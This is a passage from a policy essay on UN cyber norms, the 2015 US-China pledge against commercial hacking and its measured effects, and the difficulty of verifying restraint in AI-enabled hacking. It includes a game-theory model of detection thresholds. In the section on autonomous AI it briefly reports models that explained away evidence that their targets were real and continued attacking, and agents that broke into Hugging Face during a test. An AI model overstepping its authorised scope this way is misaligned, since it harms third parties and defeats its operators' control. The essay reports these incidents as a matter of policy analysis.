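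China and the United States prefer to make other accusations against each other. Kommersant reports that at the July plenary a Chinese diplomat accused an unnamed state, clearly the United States, of building AI into its strategies for offensive hacking and breaking a taboo on cyberwar by openly talking of destroying other countries' infrastructure. The American delegate promised to name the countries behind cyber threats, and began with Iran.

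### How a norm might work without enforcement

Norms can matter even when states break them, just as laws against theft matter even though people break them. The American scholars Finnemore and Hollis argued in *Constructing Norms for Global Cybersecurity* (2016) that agreeing on a text is only the beginning, and that a norm gains strength when governments keep invoking it, reward those who follow it and shame those who don't. This strengthening could happen in several ways, some better supported by evidence than others.

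Norms allow a government that has been attacked to say that the attacker broke a standard it had accepted, instead of only complaining of harm. Governments have done this less than diplomats hoped. Efrony and Shany, two Israeli lawyers, examined eleven cyber operations in *A Rule Book on the Shelf?* (2018) and found that victims rarely made legal claims, even when they publicly blamed a state. States prefer to keep their options open, partly because they may want to carry out similar operations themselves. Eleven well-publicised cases cannot represent all hacking, but they were the cases in which legal complaints were most likely.

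Victims can also accuse an attacker together. Allies did this over NotPetya, and on 13 July 2026 Romania and other EU members and allies jointly condemned hacking by groups that they said Russia controlled. A joint accusation is more convincing than a single one, because several intelligence services have to put their names to it. The EU says that national agencies pool what they know, all 27 members have to agree on what happened, and the response should match the severity of the attack. This process meets the 2015 experts' demand that states substantiate their accusations, but only for those who trust the agencies, because most of the evidence stays secret. Russia called the July accusations fabricated and said nobody had offered any proof.

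Sanctions penalise people and organisations involved in state hacking. In mid-July the EU and Britain sanctioned nine people and four organisations from Russia. Such sanctions have little effect on an intelligence officer who has no money in the countries imposing them and no plans to visit. Russian operations continued after the sanctions over NotPetya, although nobody knows how many there would have been without them. Governments also withhold sanctions when they want something else, as the Trump administration did over Salt Typhoon to protect a trade deal.

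Governments do occasionally act on each other's complaints. In May 2021 a ransomware gang that American officials placed in Russia forced the shutdown of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies much of the fuel on the American east coast. At a summit the next month Joe Biden gave Vladimir Putin a list of 16 kinds of infrastructure that he said should be off limits. In January 2022 Russia's security service arrested 14 alleged members of REvil, another ransomware gang, and said it had acted at America's request. This was largely what the territory norm was meant to achieve. Weeks later Russia invaded Ukraine, and the cooperation collapsed. The case suggests that dialogue can persuade a government to restrain criminals for about as long as it has a reason to please the other side.

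### What the numbers can and cannot settle

In *The Dynamics of Cyber Conflict between Rival Antagonists* (2014), the American political scientists Valeriano and Maness made one of the first serious attempts to count cyber attacks between states. They searched public sources for incidents from 2001 to 2011 between 126 pairs of states that historians class as rivals, and rated the severity of each incident. They found that only 20 pairs had hacked each other, and that most of the incidents were mild.

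This is evidence of restraint, but the restraint came before the eleven norms. States may have held back because destructive attacks are difficult and unreliable, because they feared retaliation, or because spying was more useful. The study also counted only publicly known incidents, so it probably missed a great deal of espionage. Similar data from after 2015 would be hard to interpret. Every UN member received the norms at the same time, so there is no group of countries without them to compare, and hackers became more skilful and more numerous over the same years. Neither a rise nor a fall in attacks would therefore be enough to show whether the norms had worked.

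CircleID concludes that three decades of consensus documents have not meaningfully changed how states behave. That is probably right for large states with strong intelligence services, and the cases above support it. It is less fair as a judgment of the norms under which governments should protect themselves.

Some countries and the EU have laws in line with these norms. Ghana told the July plenary that it had identified 13 sectors of critical infrastructure, whose operators must register and undergo regular audits. South Africa described a 2019 law with a similar purpose. The EU published an account of how its laws and agencies carry out each of the eleven norms. Some of this would have happened anyway, since the EU proposed its main cyber security law two years before the norms existed. But small countries often lack a template, which the norms provide. A checklist of practical steps is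 also in circulation, but governments did not adopt it in 2025 because several doubted that one list could suit every country, according to Digital Watch's *UN global mechanism on cybersecurity*. A government can follow these norms without trusting other governments, and audits make a power company safer from any attacker, including one with an AI model.

### Criminals and commercial hacking tools

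Narrower agreements have achieved more, at least on paper. The Council of Europe's Budapest Convention of 2001 is a binding treaty that requires its parties, about 80 countries, to make hacking a crime and help one another collect electronic evidence. Russia and China have never joined. Russia objected to a provision that lets foreign police obtain some data without going through the local government, and pressed for a UN treaty instead.

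The General Assembly adopted the UN Convention against Cybercrime in December 2024, and governments signed it in Hanoi the following year. Anjum and Abdalla (2026) write in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* that, more than a year after the signing, governments still dispute what role outside groups may play, and nobody has tested how the treaty works. China and Russia already want a protocol that adds more crimes. Critics fear that governments will use the treaty against journalists and dissidents, because it makes demanding data from abroad easier.

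Both conventions are about criminals, and governments do not extradite their own spies. The American charges against Russian officers have never led to a trial. The conventions could help against the gangs that now use tools like Artex, if their host governments are willing to cooperate.

The Pall Mall Process, which Britain and France launched in 2024, deals with companies that sell hacking tools, such as spyware that takes over a phone. In 2025 more than 20 governments endorsed a voluntary code that calls on them to oversee their own use of such tools and control exports more carefully. Neither Russia nor China takes part. The UN working group also expressed concern about this market, but added that states could use the tools lawfully and that developing countries should not lose access to them. Because the process focuses on sellers, it would have done little about Artex, which spread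 as free code.

### Do these texts reach AI that acts by itself?

Brazil's delegate told the July plenary that the norms had aged well because their drafters focused on actions rather than particular technologies. That is true in the simplest case, where a government sends an AI agent to shut down a foreign power station. The government has breached the infrastructure norm just as if its officers had typed the commands.

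Cyber norms are hard to apply when an AI agent does something its operators did not choose, because they use words like "knowingly" and "intentionally", which fit people giving orders. Suppose a spy agency tells an agent to copy a power company's files, and the agent crashes the control system while looking for them. The agency intended the espionage, which the norms allow, but not the crash. Anthropic's models did something comparable in 2026 when they explained away evidence that their targets were real and carried on. EU Cyber Direct observes that such autonomy strains norms "written for human-directed conduct". A government could accept that whoever launches an agent is responsible for what it does, but no UN text contains that rule.

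The norms apply even less to private developers. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, no government was behind it and the authorities could not have known in advance, so the norm against states knowingly allowing attacks from their territory did not apply. If the victim had been a foreign hospital, the norms would have supported a request from its government for Washington's help, but they don't address whether OpenAI should have run the test. The norm against spreading malicious tools also fits frontier models poorly, because they are general-purpose products that can hack.

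The law of armed conflict also has a gap that could leave civilian hackers more protected from attack when they give AI more control. Civilians lose this protection while they take a direct part in fighting. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (Saito, Godsoe and Phan, 2026) compares three civilian hackers. The first has a language model draft an attack program and then launches it, the second approves each step that an AI agent proposes, and the third gives a team of agents a broad goal and walks away. Under the Red Cross's guidance, a civilian takes a direct part only by causing harm in one step, or by playing an integral part in a specific operation that does. The first two hackers clearly take a direct part. The third may not, because the system makes the decisions that cause the harm, and the guidance would then class that person with people who design or manufacture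 weapons. The paper proposes looking at how much the human fixed in advance, but finds that no existing technical tool for governing AI records this.

Diplomats have discussed AI mostly as a threat. One paragraph of the working group's final report notes that language models have "reduced barriers to entry" for malicious hacking, although the group had no mandate to deal with AI as such. UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, a summary of the July plenary, reports that several governments described AI as a force multiplier that finds vulnerabilities automatically and helps less skilled attackers. It also reports a wish to avoid duplicating AI talks elsewhere in the UN. The first chair of the Global Mechanism, Egriselda López of El Salvador, also co-chairs the UN's new dialogue on AI governance.

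China has asked for more than that. Its diplomat complained in July that Western countries were discussing the hacking abilities of frontier models "in a narrow circle" when every country has a stake, which fairly describes Project Glasswing. The *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (Jiemian, 2026), from the conference China held that month, warned that frontier AI could threaten power, finance and telephone networks and called on leading companies to equip their models with guardrails. The statement is addressed to companies, and American companies make the most capable models, so it requires little of Beijing.

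The Global Mechanism's first working groups meet from 7 to 11 December 2026. One of them, led by Australia and Egypt, will discuss new technologies that affect critical infrastructure, which could include AI agents. It can only make recommendations, and any state can block them in the plenary.

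## Did the 2015 agreement between the United States and China reduce hacking?

In September 2015, a few months after the UN experts finished their eleven norms, the presidents of the United States and China said that their governments would not hack companies to steal secrets for their own countries' firms. The UN norms do not cover this kind of theft. The agreement is the closest thing to a direct test of Huang's proposal, because the same two countries agreed on what not to use a technology for, and a security company has published counts of Chinese intrusions from before and after the signing.

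### From Sunnylands to the threat of sanctions

According to the Council on Foreign Relations, an independent commission estimated that the United States lost more than $300 billion a year to intellectual property theft and blamed China for 50 to 80 per cent of it. The estimate includes losses from counterfeits and bribed employees, so it doesn't measure the cost of hacking alone. In February 2013 the security firm Mandiant traced years of thefts from companies to Unit 61398 of the Chinese army, and American officials backed its findings.

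In June 2013, Barack Obama raised hacking with Xi Jinping at Sunnylands, an estate in California. The White House transcript of their first evening, *Remarks by President Obama and President Xi Jinping*, records no agreement on it. Obama said they had discussed cyber security only at "the 40,000-foot level" and would go into more depth over dinner. Xi said they had touched on it briefly, called China a victim of hacking, and welcomed a new working group on the subject.

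Obama's position was weak because Snowden's disclosures had begun that same week. He argued that NSA surveillance was different from stealing trade secrets. But the disclosures also revealed that the United States had spied on foreign companies to help its trade negotiators, and hardly any other government supported the distinction, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China Cyber Deal Takes Norm Against Economic Espionage Global*.

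On 19 May 2014 the United States charged five Chinese army officers with hacking six American victims in the nuclear, metals and solar industries. Prosecutors said one officer stole pipe designs from Westinghouse while it was building power plants with a Chinese state-owned firm. These were the first hacking charges the Department of Justice had brought against known state employees. *US files first charges on hacking, infuriating China* (Tandon, 2014) reported that China summoned the American ambassador and suspended cooperation on cyber issues. The suspension halted the working group that the two governments had agreed to set up 13 months earlier.

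In April 2015 Obama signed an order that let the Treasury freeze the assets of people and companies that profited from hacked trade secrets. By the end of August newspapers were reporting that officials had prepared sanctions against Chinese firms. On 16 September, just before Xi's state visit, Obama called the thefts "an act of aggression that has to stop" and said he was ready to take countermeasures. *U.S.–China Cyber Agreement* (Rollins, Lawrence and colleagues, 2015) cites press reports that China arrested a handful of hackers at Washington's urging before Xi travelled. By mid-October the Treasury had still not used the order against anyone.

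### What the two governments promised

On 25 September 2015, at the White House, Obama and Xi announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", including trade secrets and confidential business information. The written version covers only theft committed "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". *The Obama-Xi Summit and the Prospects for a Global Norm* (Burke, 2021) states that no Chinese leader had previously recognised the American distinction between hacking for business and hacking for national security.

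The promise covers only governments and the people they knowingly support. Xi told Obama that he could not guarantee the behaviour of all of China's 1.3 billion people, and Obama agreed that nobody could. Whether a theft breaks the promise also depends on its purpose. If hackers working for China copy the design of a navigation chip from an American company, China has broken its promise if they pass it to a Chinese manufacturer that wants to sell cheaper chips, but not if they pass it to the navy's missile engineers. The hackers do the same thing in both cases, and the victim can't see where the files went.

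The agreement did not restrict ordinary spying. In the summer of 2015, the United States had disclosed the theft of personnel records on more than 20 million people from its Office of Personnel Management, and the agreement did not forbid a repeat. The Diplomat's *Did the Obama-Xi Cyber Agreement Work?* explains that Washington wanted its own agencies to remain free to take foreign military and commercial secrets for national security purposes. Both governments denied ever doing what the agreement did prohibit, though American evidence indicated that China had done a great deal of it.

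The two countries also agreed to answer each other's requests for help with investigations, hold regular high-level talks and set up a hotline. They created no way to check whether the other side kept its word. In *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (White House, 2015), Obama asked, "Are words followed by actions?" and said his government would be watching.

### What FireEye counted

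FireEye, which had bought Mandiant, sold network-monitoring software and investigated break-ins at companies, so it saw many Chinese intrusions first-hand. Its report *Redline Drawn* (2016) identifies 262 successful break-ins between February 2013 and May 2016 by 72 groups that FireEye suspected of being based in China or serving Chinese interests. Of these, 182 were against American organisations and 80 were against organisations in 25 other countries.

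FireEye published its monthly series only as a chart. Chua (2017) estimated the values by eye in *2015 U.S.–China Cyber Agreement*, a master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School. The table combines some of these estimates with figures for the earlier months from Segal's *The U.S.-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later* and FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016).

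| Month | Active intrusions | Events |
|---|---|---|
| February 2013 | about 60 | Mandiant exposes Unit 61398 |
| April 2014 | more than 70 | Last month before the indictments |
| December 2014 | about 35 | |
| August 2015 | about 15 | Press reports of planned sanctions |
| September 2015 | about 10 | Obama and Xi announce the agreement |
| May 2016 | about 3 | |

The count fell by about 67 between April 2014 and May 2016. About 60 of that drop came before or during the month of the signing, so the agreement could account for at most about a tenth of it.

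Even that tenth might have happened without the agreement. From April 2014 to August 2015 the number of active intrusions fell by about 9 per cent a month. At that rate it would have reached about six in May 2016, compared with the three that FireEye saw. The months just before the summit may already reflect the threat of sanctions. A projection using only the fall up to December 2014, before Obama signed the sanctions order, gives about eight. On either estimate, the pressure and diplomacy of 2015 reduced the number of active intrusions in May 2016 by about three to five, when the monthly total had once been above 70. Both estimates assume that the fall would have continued by itself. If the number would instead have levelled off at 15 or 20, the agreement had a larger effect than estimated here.

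Chua thinks the agreement accelerated a decline in hacking that had already begun. He finds that intrusions fell by 57 per cent in the nine months before the agreement and by 70 per cent in the nine months from September 2015. But the 70 per cent fall is a drop from ten intrusions to three. If he had read the last point on the chart as four, the fall would be 60 per cent, about the same as before the agreement. Chua also takes it as a sign of stability that the count varied much less from month to month after the agreement. Counts close to zero have little room to vary, so this would have happened whatever caused the fall.

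The last few months are also the least reliable. Companies often take months to notice a break-in, so in June 2016 FireEye could not yet have known about some intrusions under way that spring. The national security blog emptywheel made this point at the time, and complained that FireEye had not broken down where the decline was taking place. Later discoveries would raise the figures after the signing more than those before it, so the chart probably makes the agreement look more effective than it was.

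Chua also checked a public log of cyber attacks around the world kept by the security engineer Paolo Passeri. The log's monthly average rose from about 73 attacks in 2014 to 85 in 2015 and 89 in 2016. Since it does not separate Chinese attacks from the rest, it neither supports nor contradicts FireEye's findings.

### What officials and other companies saw

Early signs suggested that the agreement had not reduced hacking. Three weeks after the summit, security companies reported new attacks on pharmaceutical firms, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Top Five Cyber Policy Developments 2015*. Bill Evanina, the head of American counterintelligence, said there was "no indication" that anything had changed.

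By mid-2016, John Carlin, the assistant attorney general who oversaw national security cases, agreed with FireEye that the attacks had become fewer but more focused. Other officials were more careful, and one told Reuters, in a story NDTV ran as *Chinese Economic Cyber Espionage Plummets in the US*, that the government was not ready to say China was fully complying.

FireEye's report of a decline in Chinese hacking is fairly convincing because the company sells protection against Chinese hackers and had no commercial reason to report good news. That summer it cut its revenue forecast for 2016 by around $70 million and announced job losses, partly because hacked companies needed shorter and smaller investigations. International Business Times' *Decline in Chinese hacking causes cybersecurity firm FireEye to slash jobs* connects this to the fall in Chinese activity.

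Thirteen groups kept breaking into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan after the summit. In April and May 2016, three of them got into four firms that make semiconductors or the chemicals for them. FireEye did not see them take anything, though FedScoop's *Experts* reports that one of its analysts said the aim in at least one case was to steal valuable designs. Another group had access to an American technology company's network from August 2015 to March 2016 and collected files on navigation software. FireEye said it could not classify such cases as commercial or military spying, since navigation technology is as useful to an army as to a manufacturer.

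Some hackers may just have switched to targets outside the United States, which would still be an improvement from Washington's point of view. Segal cites the Russian security firm Kaspersky, which found that Chinese hacking of Russia's defence, nuclear and aviation industries nearly tripled in the first seven months of 2016. FireEye had few customers in Russia and would have missed most of this hacking.

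### Why the hacking fell

The decline began in mid-2014, before the agreement and just after the indictments, and this timing is the best evidence of its cause. Several American analysts credit the indictments. Nobody expected the five officers to stand trial, but by naming them the United States showed that it could trace a theft to a particular person in a particular unit. This probably mattered more to Beijing than the legal proceedings did. Others doubted at the time that the indictments had worked, because China reacted furiously in public and broke off the talks.

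The threat of sanctions came too late to have started the decline, but its timing fits the sharp drop between July and September 2015 and the signing of the agreement. FireEye suspected that China might have arranged that drop to avoid embarrassment during Xi's visit. Sanctions would have hurt companies that sell abroad and borrow from foreign banks, and Chinese leaders care much more about those companies than about whether an officer can travel abroad. When Obama asked for restraint at Sunnylands in 2013, he had no threat to back the request and got no promise, but when he asked in 2015 with sanctions ready, he got one within weeks.

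China also had its own reasons to reduce hacking. In January 2013 Xi had begun a campaign against corruption, which extended to officials who used state resources for private profit. Some army hackers apparently did this by selling their services to companies after hours. The Cipher Brief's *Why Beijing Is Curbing Industrial Spying on the West* reports that some of the groups attacking American firms were also attacking Chinese ones, which Xi presumably did not welcome. In February 2014 he took personal charge of a new body overseeing internet security. On the last day of 2015 the army moved its hackers into a new Strategic Support Force, a separate branch under tighter control.

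The corruption campaign by itself does not explain the decline well, because intrusions were still rising more than a year after it started. The new force arrived after most of the decline had happened. But Xi was taking control of the army throughout 2014 and 2015, and units that expect a reorganisation may well cut back on work that nobody at the top has approved. Researchers at RAND suggested that the agreement also helped him at home, by letting him rein in freelance hackers while blaming the Americans for the new rules.

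Some of the hacking may have moved to other groups rather than stopped. Unnamed officials told the Washington Post in 2015 that the indictments had pushed much of it from the army to the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. The ministry's hackers had a reputation for being more careful. If they took over, FireEye would have seen the clumsy army groups disappear but missed some of their replacements. Dave Aitel, a former NSA official whom Segal quotes, argued that a state able to hack any target doesn't need to hack them all.

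FireEye has some evidence against the stealth explanation. The groups it still saw used the same tools, servers and habits as before, and it found no coordinated change of method. This is reasonable evidence about the groups FireEye knew, some of which it had watched since 2005, but not about hackers it had never noticed.

These causes could all have played a part, and one country and one sequence of events are not enough to separate their effects cleanly. Kevin Mandia, FireEye's chief executive, said of the various pressures on China that "they all contributed". Most likely, exposure and Xi's reforms reduced the army's hacking from 2014, fear of sanctions reduced it further in mid-2015, and the agreement then helped keep it low for a while. Much of the hacking that disappeared from view probably moved to the Ministry of State Security.

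### The norm spreads, then weakens

The agreement was more successful as diplomacy than as arms control. Before it, the United States had argued almost alone that governments may spy for security but not for business. A month after the agreement, Britain signed a similar deal with China. In November 2015 the leaders of the G20, which includes Russia, India and Brazil, declared in Antalya that no country should steal intellectual property by hacking to give its companies an advantage. Their wording was nearly identical to the American text. Australia reached a similar understanding with China in April 2017.

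The talks also produced some practical cooperation. American and Chinese officials held three rounds between December 2015 and December 2016, agreed on how to ask each other for help, and opened the hotline in August 2016. They took down some botnets and fake websites together. China sent senior people to the second round even after the American secretary of homeland security withdrew because of a mass shooting in Orlando. But the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, handled China's side of the hotline, while the army and the Ministry of State Security were accused of the hacking. Just after the summit, Rollins and colleagues noted doubts about whether the promise reflected the army's intentions.

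The Trump administration renewed the commitment in October 2017, and the following month American prosecutors charged three employees of a Chinese security firm, Boyusec, with stealing from several companies. One victim was Trimble, which lost files on a commercial navigation product in January 2016, less than four months after the summit. Prosecutors did not accuse the Chinese government, although independent researchers had already tied Boyusec to the Ministry of State Security.

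In early 2018 opinion was still divided. CNAS (2018), a Washington think tank, found fairly little evidence of intrusions that plainly broke the agreement, but said its terms were so ambiguous that a breach would be hard to prove. The Diplomat reported that a study by American counterintelligence officials implied that the agreement might have had its intended effect. It also warned that loud accusations could backfire if China believed it had been complying.

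In March 2018 the US Trade Representative concluded that China was still stealing trade secrets by hacking, and the first tariffs followed in July. In September the Australian Strategic Policy Institute published a study of China's record under its agreements with several countries. Segal's *China Still Stealing Western Intellectual Property* introduced the study. The study found that attacks on companies were continuing and had become more targeted. In November a senior NSA official, Rob Joyce, said that China had gone well beyond the limits of the 2015 agreement.

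The Justice Department made the fullest accusation on 20 December 2018, when it charged two Chinese men with hacking on behalf of the Ministry of State Security. Their group broke into companies that manage other companies' computer systems and used that access to reach clients in at least a dozen countries, much as Storm-0940 later did through ConnectWise. Rod Rosenstein, the deputy attorney general, said this broke China's promise, and Britain and Australia made similar statements. China denied the accusation. Prosecutors said the campaign began in about 2014, so it was running while FireEye's count was falling towards zero, and FireEye probably missed part of it.

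Burke offers several reasons for the failure. China may never have meant to keep the promise for long. Xi may have regarded it as a personal understanding with Obama that ended when Obama left office. Or the two sides may never have agreed on the line between commerce and security, which Trump's officials blurred further by describing economic security as national security. Another reason is that China had less to gain from restraint once the tariffs began. It could avoid punishment in 2015 by holding back, but by 2018 it was being punished over a long list of trade practices, and restraint in hacking alone would not have spared it.

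### Did the truce last three months?

Obama and Xi made their agreement in Washington, more than two years after a meeting at Sunnylands that produced no truce. ChinaTalk got the place wrong when it criticised Huang's faith in dialogue, writing that Obama had tried to negotiate limits with Xi at Sunnylands and that "that truce lasted maybe three months".

One to three years is a fairer estimate than three months if a truce means that hacking of American companies stayed well below its earlier level. FireEye's count was still at its lowest eight months after the signing, and the American government did not publicly declare the agreement broken until 2018. If a truce means that nobody broke the rule, it ended within three weeks, when security firms were already reporting attacks on drug companies. ChinaTalk is still right that the agreement decayed and that the Americans had no good way to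 stop this.

### What has changed since 2015

The 2015 promise covered only the theft of trade secrets for commercial gain. It left other hacking alone, including hacking by armies, so each government kept the spying it valued most. An agreement on "what not to use the AI for" would be much wider. The two governments could instead renew the old promise, but the division between commerce and security on which it rested is now less clear. Washington restricts chip sales to China on security grounds, and Beijing treats AI and semiconductors as matters of national survival. If Chinese spies stole the weights of a frontier model from Anthropic or OpenAI, they would be taking both a company's most valuable product and a tool for military hacking, and each government could classify the theft as commercial or military as it liked.

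The threat of sanctions is also less credible now. The Treasury still has the power that Obama gave it in 2015, and Bessent has threatened sanctions over Chinese AI models. But the same administration shelved sanctions over Salt Typhoon to protect a trade deal, which is roughly the reverse of what Obama did before Xi's visit. China has also learned to threaten back in a way that Obama did not face in September 2015. ChinaTalk notes that the administration wound down an extension of its export controls after Beijing tightened its controls on rare earths, the metals that many electronic and military products need.

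Cheating has become harder to detect in some ways and easier in others. In 2015 the Americans could trace thefts to a known army unit whose hackers reused their tools for years. Chinese groups now hide behind hijacked household devices, and a freely copied tool like Artex leaves similar traces whoever runs it. But Microsoft, Amazon and the AI companies see far more of the world's computing than FireEye did, and fast, noisy AI agents attract attention. Even a perfect record of break-ins would not show whether China had broken the 2015 agreement, because that depended on what the thief meant to do with the files.

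## Could anyone check an agreement not to misuse AI for hacking?

In 2015 Washington could check China's promise only by waiting for hacked companies to notice and then guessing what the thieves wanted the files for. To check a promise about AI, investigators would also have to work out what tool the intruder had used. If two governments agreed never to use AI models to attack power grids, for example, a model's commands would look the same as a person's in the grid operator's records, apart from their speed.

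Governments have nevertheless checked promises about weapons for a century, often with rivals they expected to cheat. Specialists call this verification.

### How governments checked ships and missiles

Under the INF Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) describes how thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, for thirteen years and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. A missile is large and has to leave the factory, so a few people at the gate could check whether each country was keeping its promise.

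Some treaties needed no inspectors. In 1922 and 1930 the great naval powers limited their warships, and their intelligence services could recognise a battleship under construction by its heavy armour and large guns. In the 1970s the superpowers counted each other's missile silos by satellite and promised not to interfere with those satellites.

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) attributes these successes to two properties of a technology. One is how easily an outsider can tell its military form from its civilian form, which determines how closely inspectors have to look. The other is how widely armies and businesses use it, which determines how many unrelated secrets inspectors would see. Warships are common but easy to recognise, so states could check them from a distance. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations looks like one that enriches it for bombs, but nuclear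 plants are few and isolated, so governments could let inspectors in without exposing the rest of their armed forces.

Missiles are the best evidence for the theory, because the technology changed while the rivalry continued. In 1964 the superpowers discussed a freeze on missiles, but Soviet space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites as Soviet missiles. The Americans asked for inspections to tell the two apart, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in hardened silos, and the space rockets had become larger and flew from well-known sites. The Americans stopped asking for inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits.

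The opposite change happened in space. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and by the 1980s armies and companies both depended on satellites. Three rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed. The last took place between 1987 and 1989, when the same governments were accepting intrusive inspections of their missiles.

Vaynman and Volpe put cyber weapons in the same "dead zone" as modern space technology because they are hard to recognise and widespread, and they expect military AI to end up there too. Their evidence is limited because they graded the 24 technologies themselves and only five fall in the dead zone. Governments may also have avoided treaties limiting hacking simply because they find it useful. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, goes further and calls it a category error to treat AI as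 a weapon that governments can count and cap, because AI is a general-purpose technology.

Even when inspectors know what to look for, a government may not want them to look. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that a deal must reveal enough to expose cheating but not enough to help an enemy attack. After the Gulf War, they write, Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors because it thought the United States would use what they learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein. This sustained the suspicion that Iraq still had weapons programmes, and so contributed to the 2003 war.

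How much checking an agreement needs is partly a political question. In early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and Washington wanted seven. Instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt to accept. The treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests.

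### What a cyber inspector would look for

A hacking tool is computer code, and a spy agency can keep a copy on any machine it owns. *An Inspection Regime for Cyber Weapons* (Roguski, 2021) concludes that inspectors would need access to a government's entire network, which no state would accept. Inspection would also ruin some of the tools. A missile still works after an inspector has seen it, but a zero-day, which exploits a flaw unknown to the software's maker, stops working soon after the other side learns of it, because the maker can issue a patch. In 2017 Rob Joyce, then the White House's cyber security coordinator, called immediate disclosure of such flaws "tantamount to unilateral disarmament".

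Even if inspectors got in and found a team using an AI model to search Windows for flaws, they might not be able to tell whether the team was protecting its own government's computers, which run Windows, or preparing to attack someone else's. The team might intend to do both and not yet have decided how to use any particular flaw. Practice attacks on a simulated network are just as ambiguous, because defenders learn from them too. Burgers and Robinson observe in *Keep Dreaming* that states increasingly treat offensive methods as the best defence.

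Inspectors might also check the wrong organizations. The Boyusec hackers, for instance, worked for a private firm. A treaty could cover contractors, but a government can hire new ones faster than inspectors can find them, and tools like Artex are free to anyone.

Governments could try to check by spying, as they did with satellites. *Why Are There No Cyber Arms Control Agreements?* (Borghard and Lonergan, 2018) explains why this works badly for hacking. A satellite only watches, but a spy who wants to see another country's hacking tools has to break into its networks. The other country can't tell whether the intruder is checking the treaty or preparing an attack, and may retaliate, so the checking could cause the crisis the treaty was supposed to prevent.

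Dahinden (2022), in *How Can Arms Control and Disarmament Contribute to a Secure Cyberspace?*, still finds the experience of arms control relevant, partly because it shows how such agreements come about. Borghard and Lonergan's objections apply mainly to limits on what tools a state may own. They also see room for measures short of arms control, such as those that help rivals communicate.

### How often must cheating come to light?

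Whoever checks the agreement only needs to catch enough violations to make cheating not worth the risk. A simple game theory model gives an idea of how many that is.

Two states agree to restrain their hacking, and each gains *c* in every period while restraint lasts. A state that cheats gains an extra *g* once. The other side detects the cheating with probability *p*, and if it does, restraint ends and both sides gain nothing from then on. States value future gains less, so a gain in the next period is worth *d* times the same gain now, where *d* is between 0 and 1.

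A state that keeps its promise expects *c* now, *dc* in the next period, *d²c* in the one after, and so on. Everything after the current period adds up to *dc*/(1 − *d*), and a cheat loses this with probability *p*. Restraint therefore holds only if the expected loss is at least as large as the gain:

*p* × *dc*/(1 − *d*) ≥ *g*

Rearranging gives the lowest probability of detection that will do:

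*p* ≥ *g*(1 − *d*)/(*cd*)

The threshold is the same for a state that plans to cheat in every period.

If *d* = 0.9 and *g* = 2*c*, cheating brings in two periods' worth of the benefits of restraint, and the future is worth 9*c*. A state will then cheat unless the chance of detection is at least two in nine, or about 0.22, so the agreement will hold even if the checker misses more than three-quarters of violations. If *d* = 0.5, the future is worth only *c*, which is less than the 2*c* from cheating. The required probability is then 2, which is impossible, so even certain detection would not sustain the agreement.

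The table gives these results and some variations.

| Value of the future (*d*) | Gain from cheating (*g*) | Complication | Lowest *p* that works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2*c* | None | 0.22 |
| 0.9 | 6*c* | None | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 10*c* | None | None |
| 0.5 | 2*c* | None | None |
| 0.9 | 2*c* | Detection comes four periods later | 0.34 |
| 0.9 | 2*c* | 5% chance per period of a false accusation | 0.37 |

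Nobody has measured these quantities for real governments, so the numbers are only illustrative. The model is more useful for working out the direction of AI's effect.

AI probably raises *g*, because a state that cheats can now attack many more targets at once. But *c* includes the benefit of not being attacked by the other side, which also rises as that side's hackers improve. Only the ratio of *g* to *c* matters, and it may hardly change for two countries with similar models and similarly exposed networks. For a country well ahead, *g* grows while *c* does not, because it has less to fear from its rival. The head start that Patel wanted for American defenders would therefore also make an American promise of restraint harder to believe.

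The effect on *p* is unclear. Defenders can use AI to search their records for intruders, and today's AI agents are fairly easy to detect. But in the model, the victim must identify the culprit as well as notice the attack. Burgers and Robinson note that hackers can impersonate one another by copying each other's methods, and AI should make this easier.

AI may do most damage through *d*. A government that expects a decisive lead within two years has little reason to value the benefits restraint would bring in ten. Daley similarly argues that, under limits on training AI, the leading country would have no incentive to accept monitoring if it expected its lead to last. Older treaties had the same weakness. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, Russia stopped taking part in the transparency measures of New START, its last big nuclear treaty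 with the United States, a year after invading Ukraine. The measures still worked, but Russia no longer valued the relationship enough to continue them.

Slow detection has much the same effect as a low *d*, because it delays the punishment. If a period is a year and the victim takes five years to discover the cheating, as some of Volt Typhoon's victims did, the delay is four years longer than in the basic model and the required probability rises from 0.22 to 0.34.

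The model leaves out false accusations. If an honest state has a 5% chance each period of being blamed for something it did not do, restraint will eventually collapse even if nobody cheats. This makes honesty less valuable and raises the required probability to 0.37. Forgery therefore does harm both by hiding real cheats and by incriminating honest states.

The model also assumes that the victim will carry out the punishment, but the victim may have reasons not to, as Washington did over Salt Typhoon. States are often reluctant even to make a formal accusation. The treaty banning chemical weapons lets any member demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, but no member has ever done so. Finally, this model leaves out the risks of raising *p*. In Coe and Vaynman's fuller version, a state can raise the chance of detection by opening itself to monitoring, but its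 rival then learns things that would help in a war. Their model includes undetected cheating but not false alarms.

### What six layers of checks would reveal

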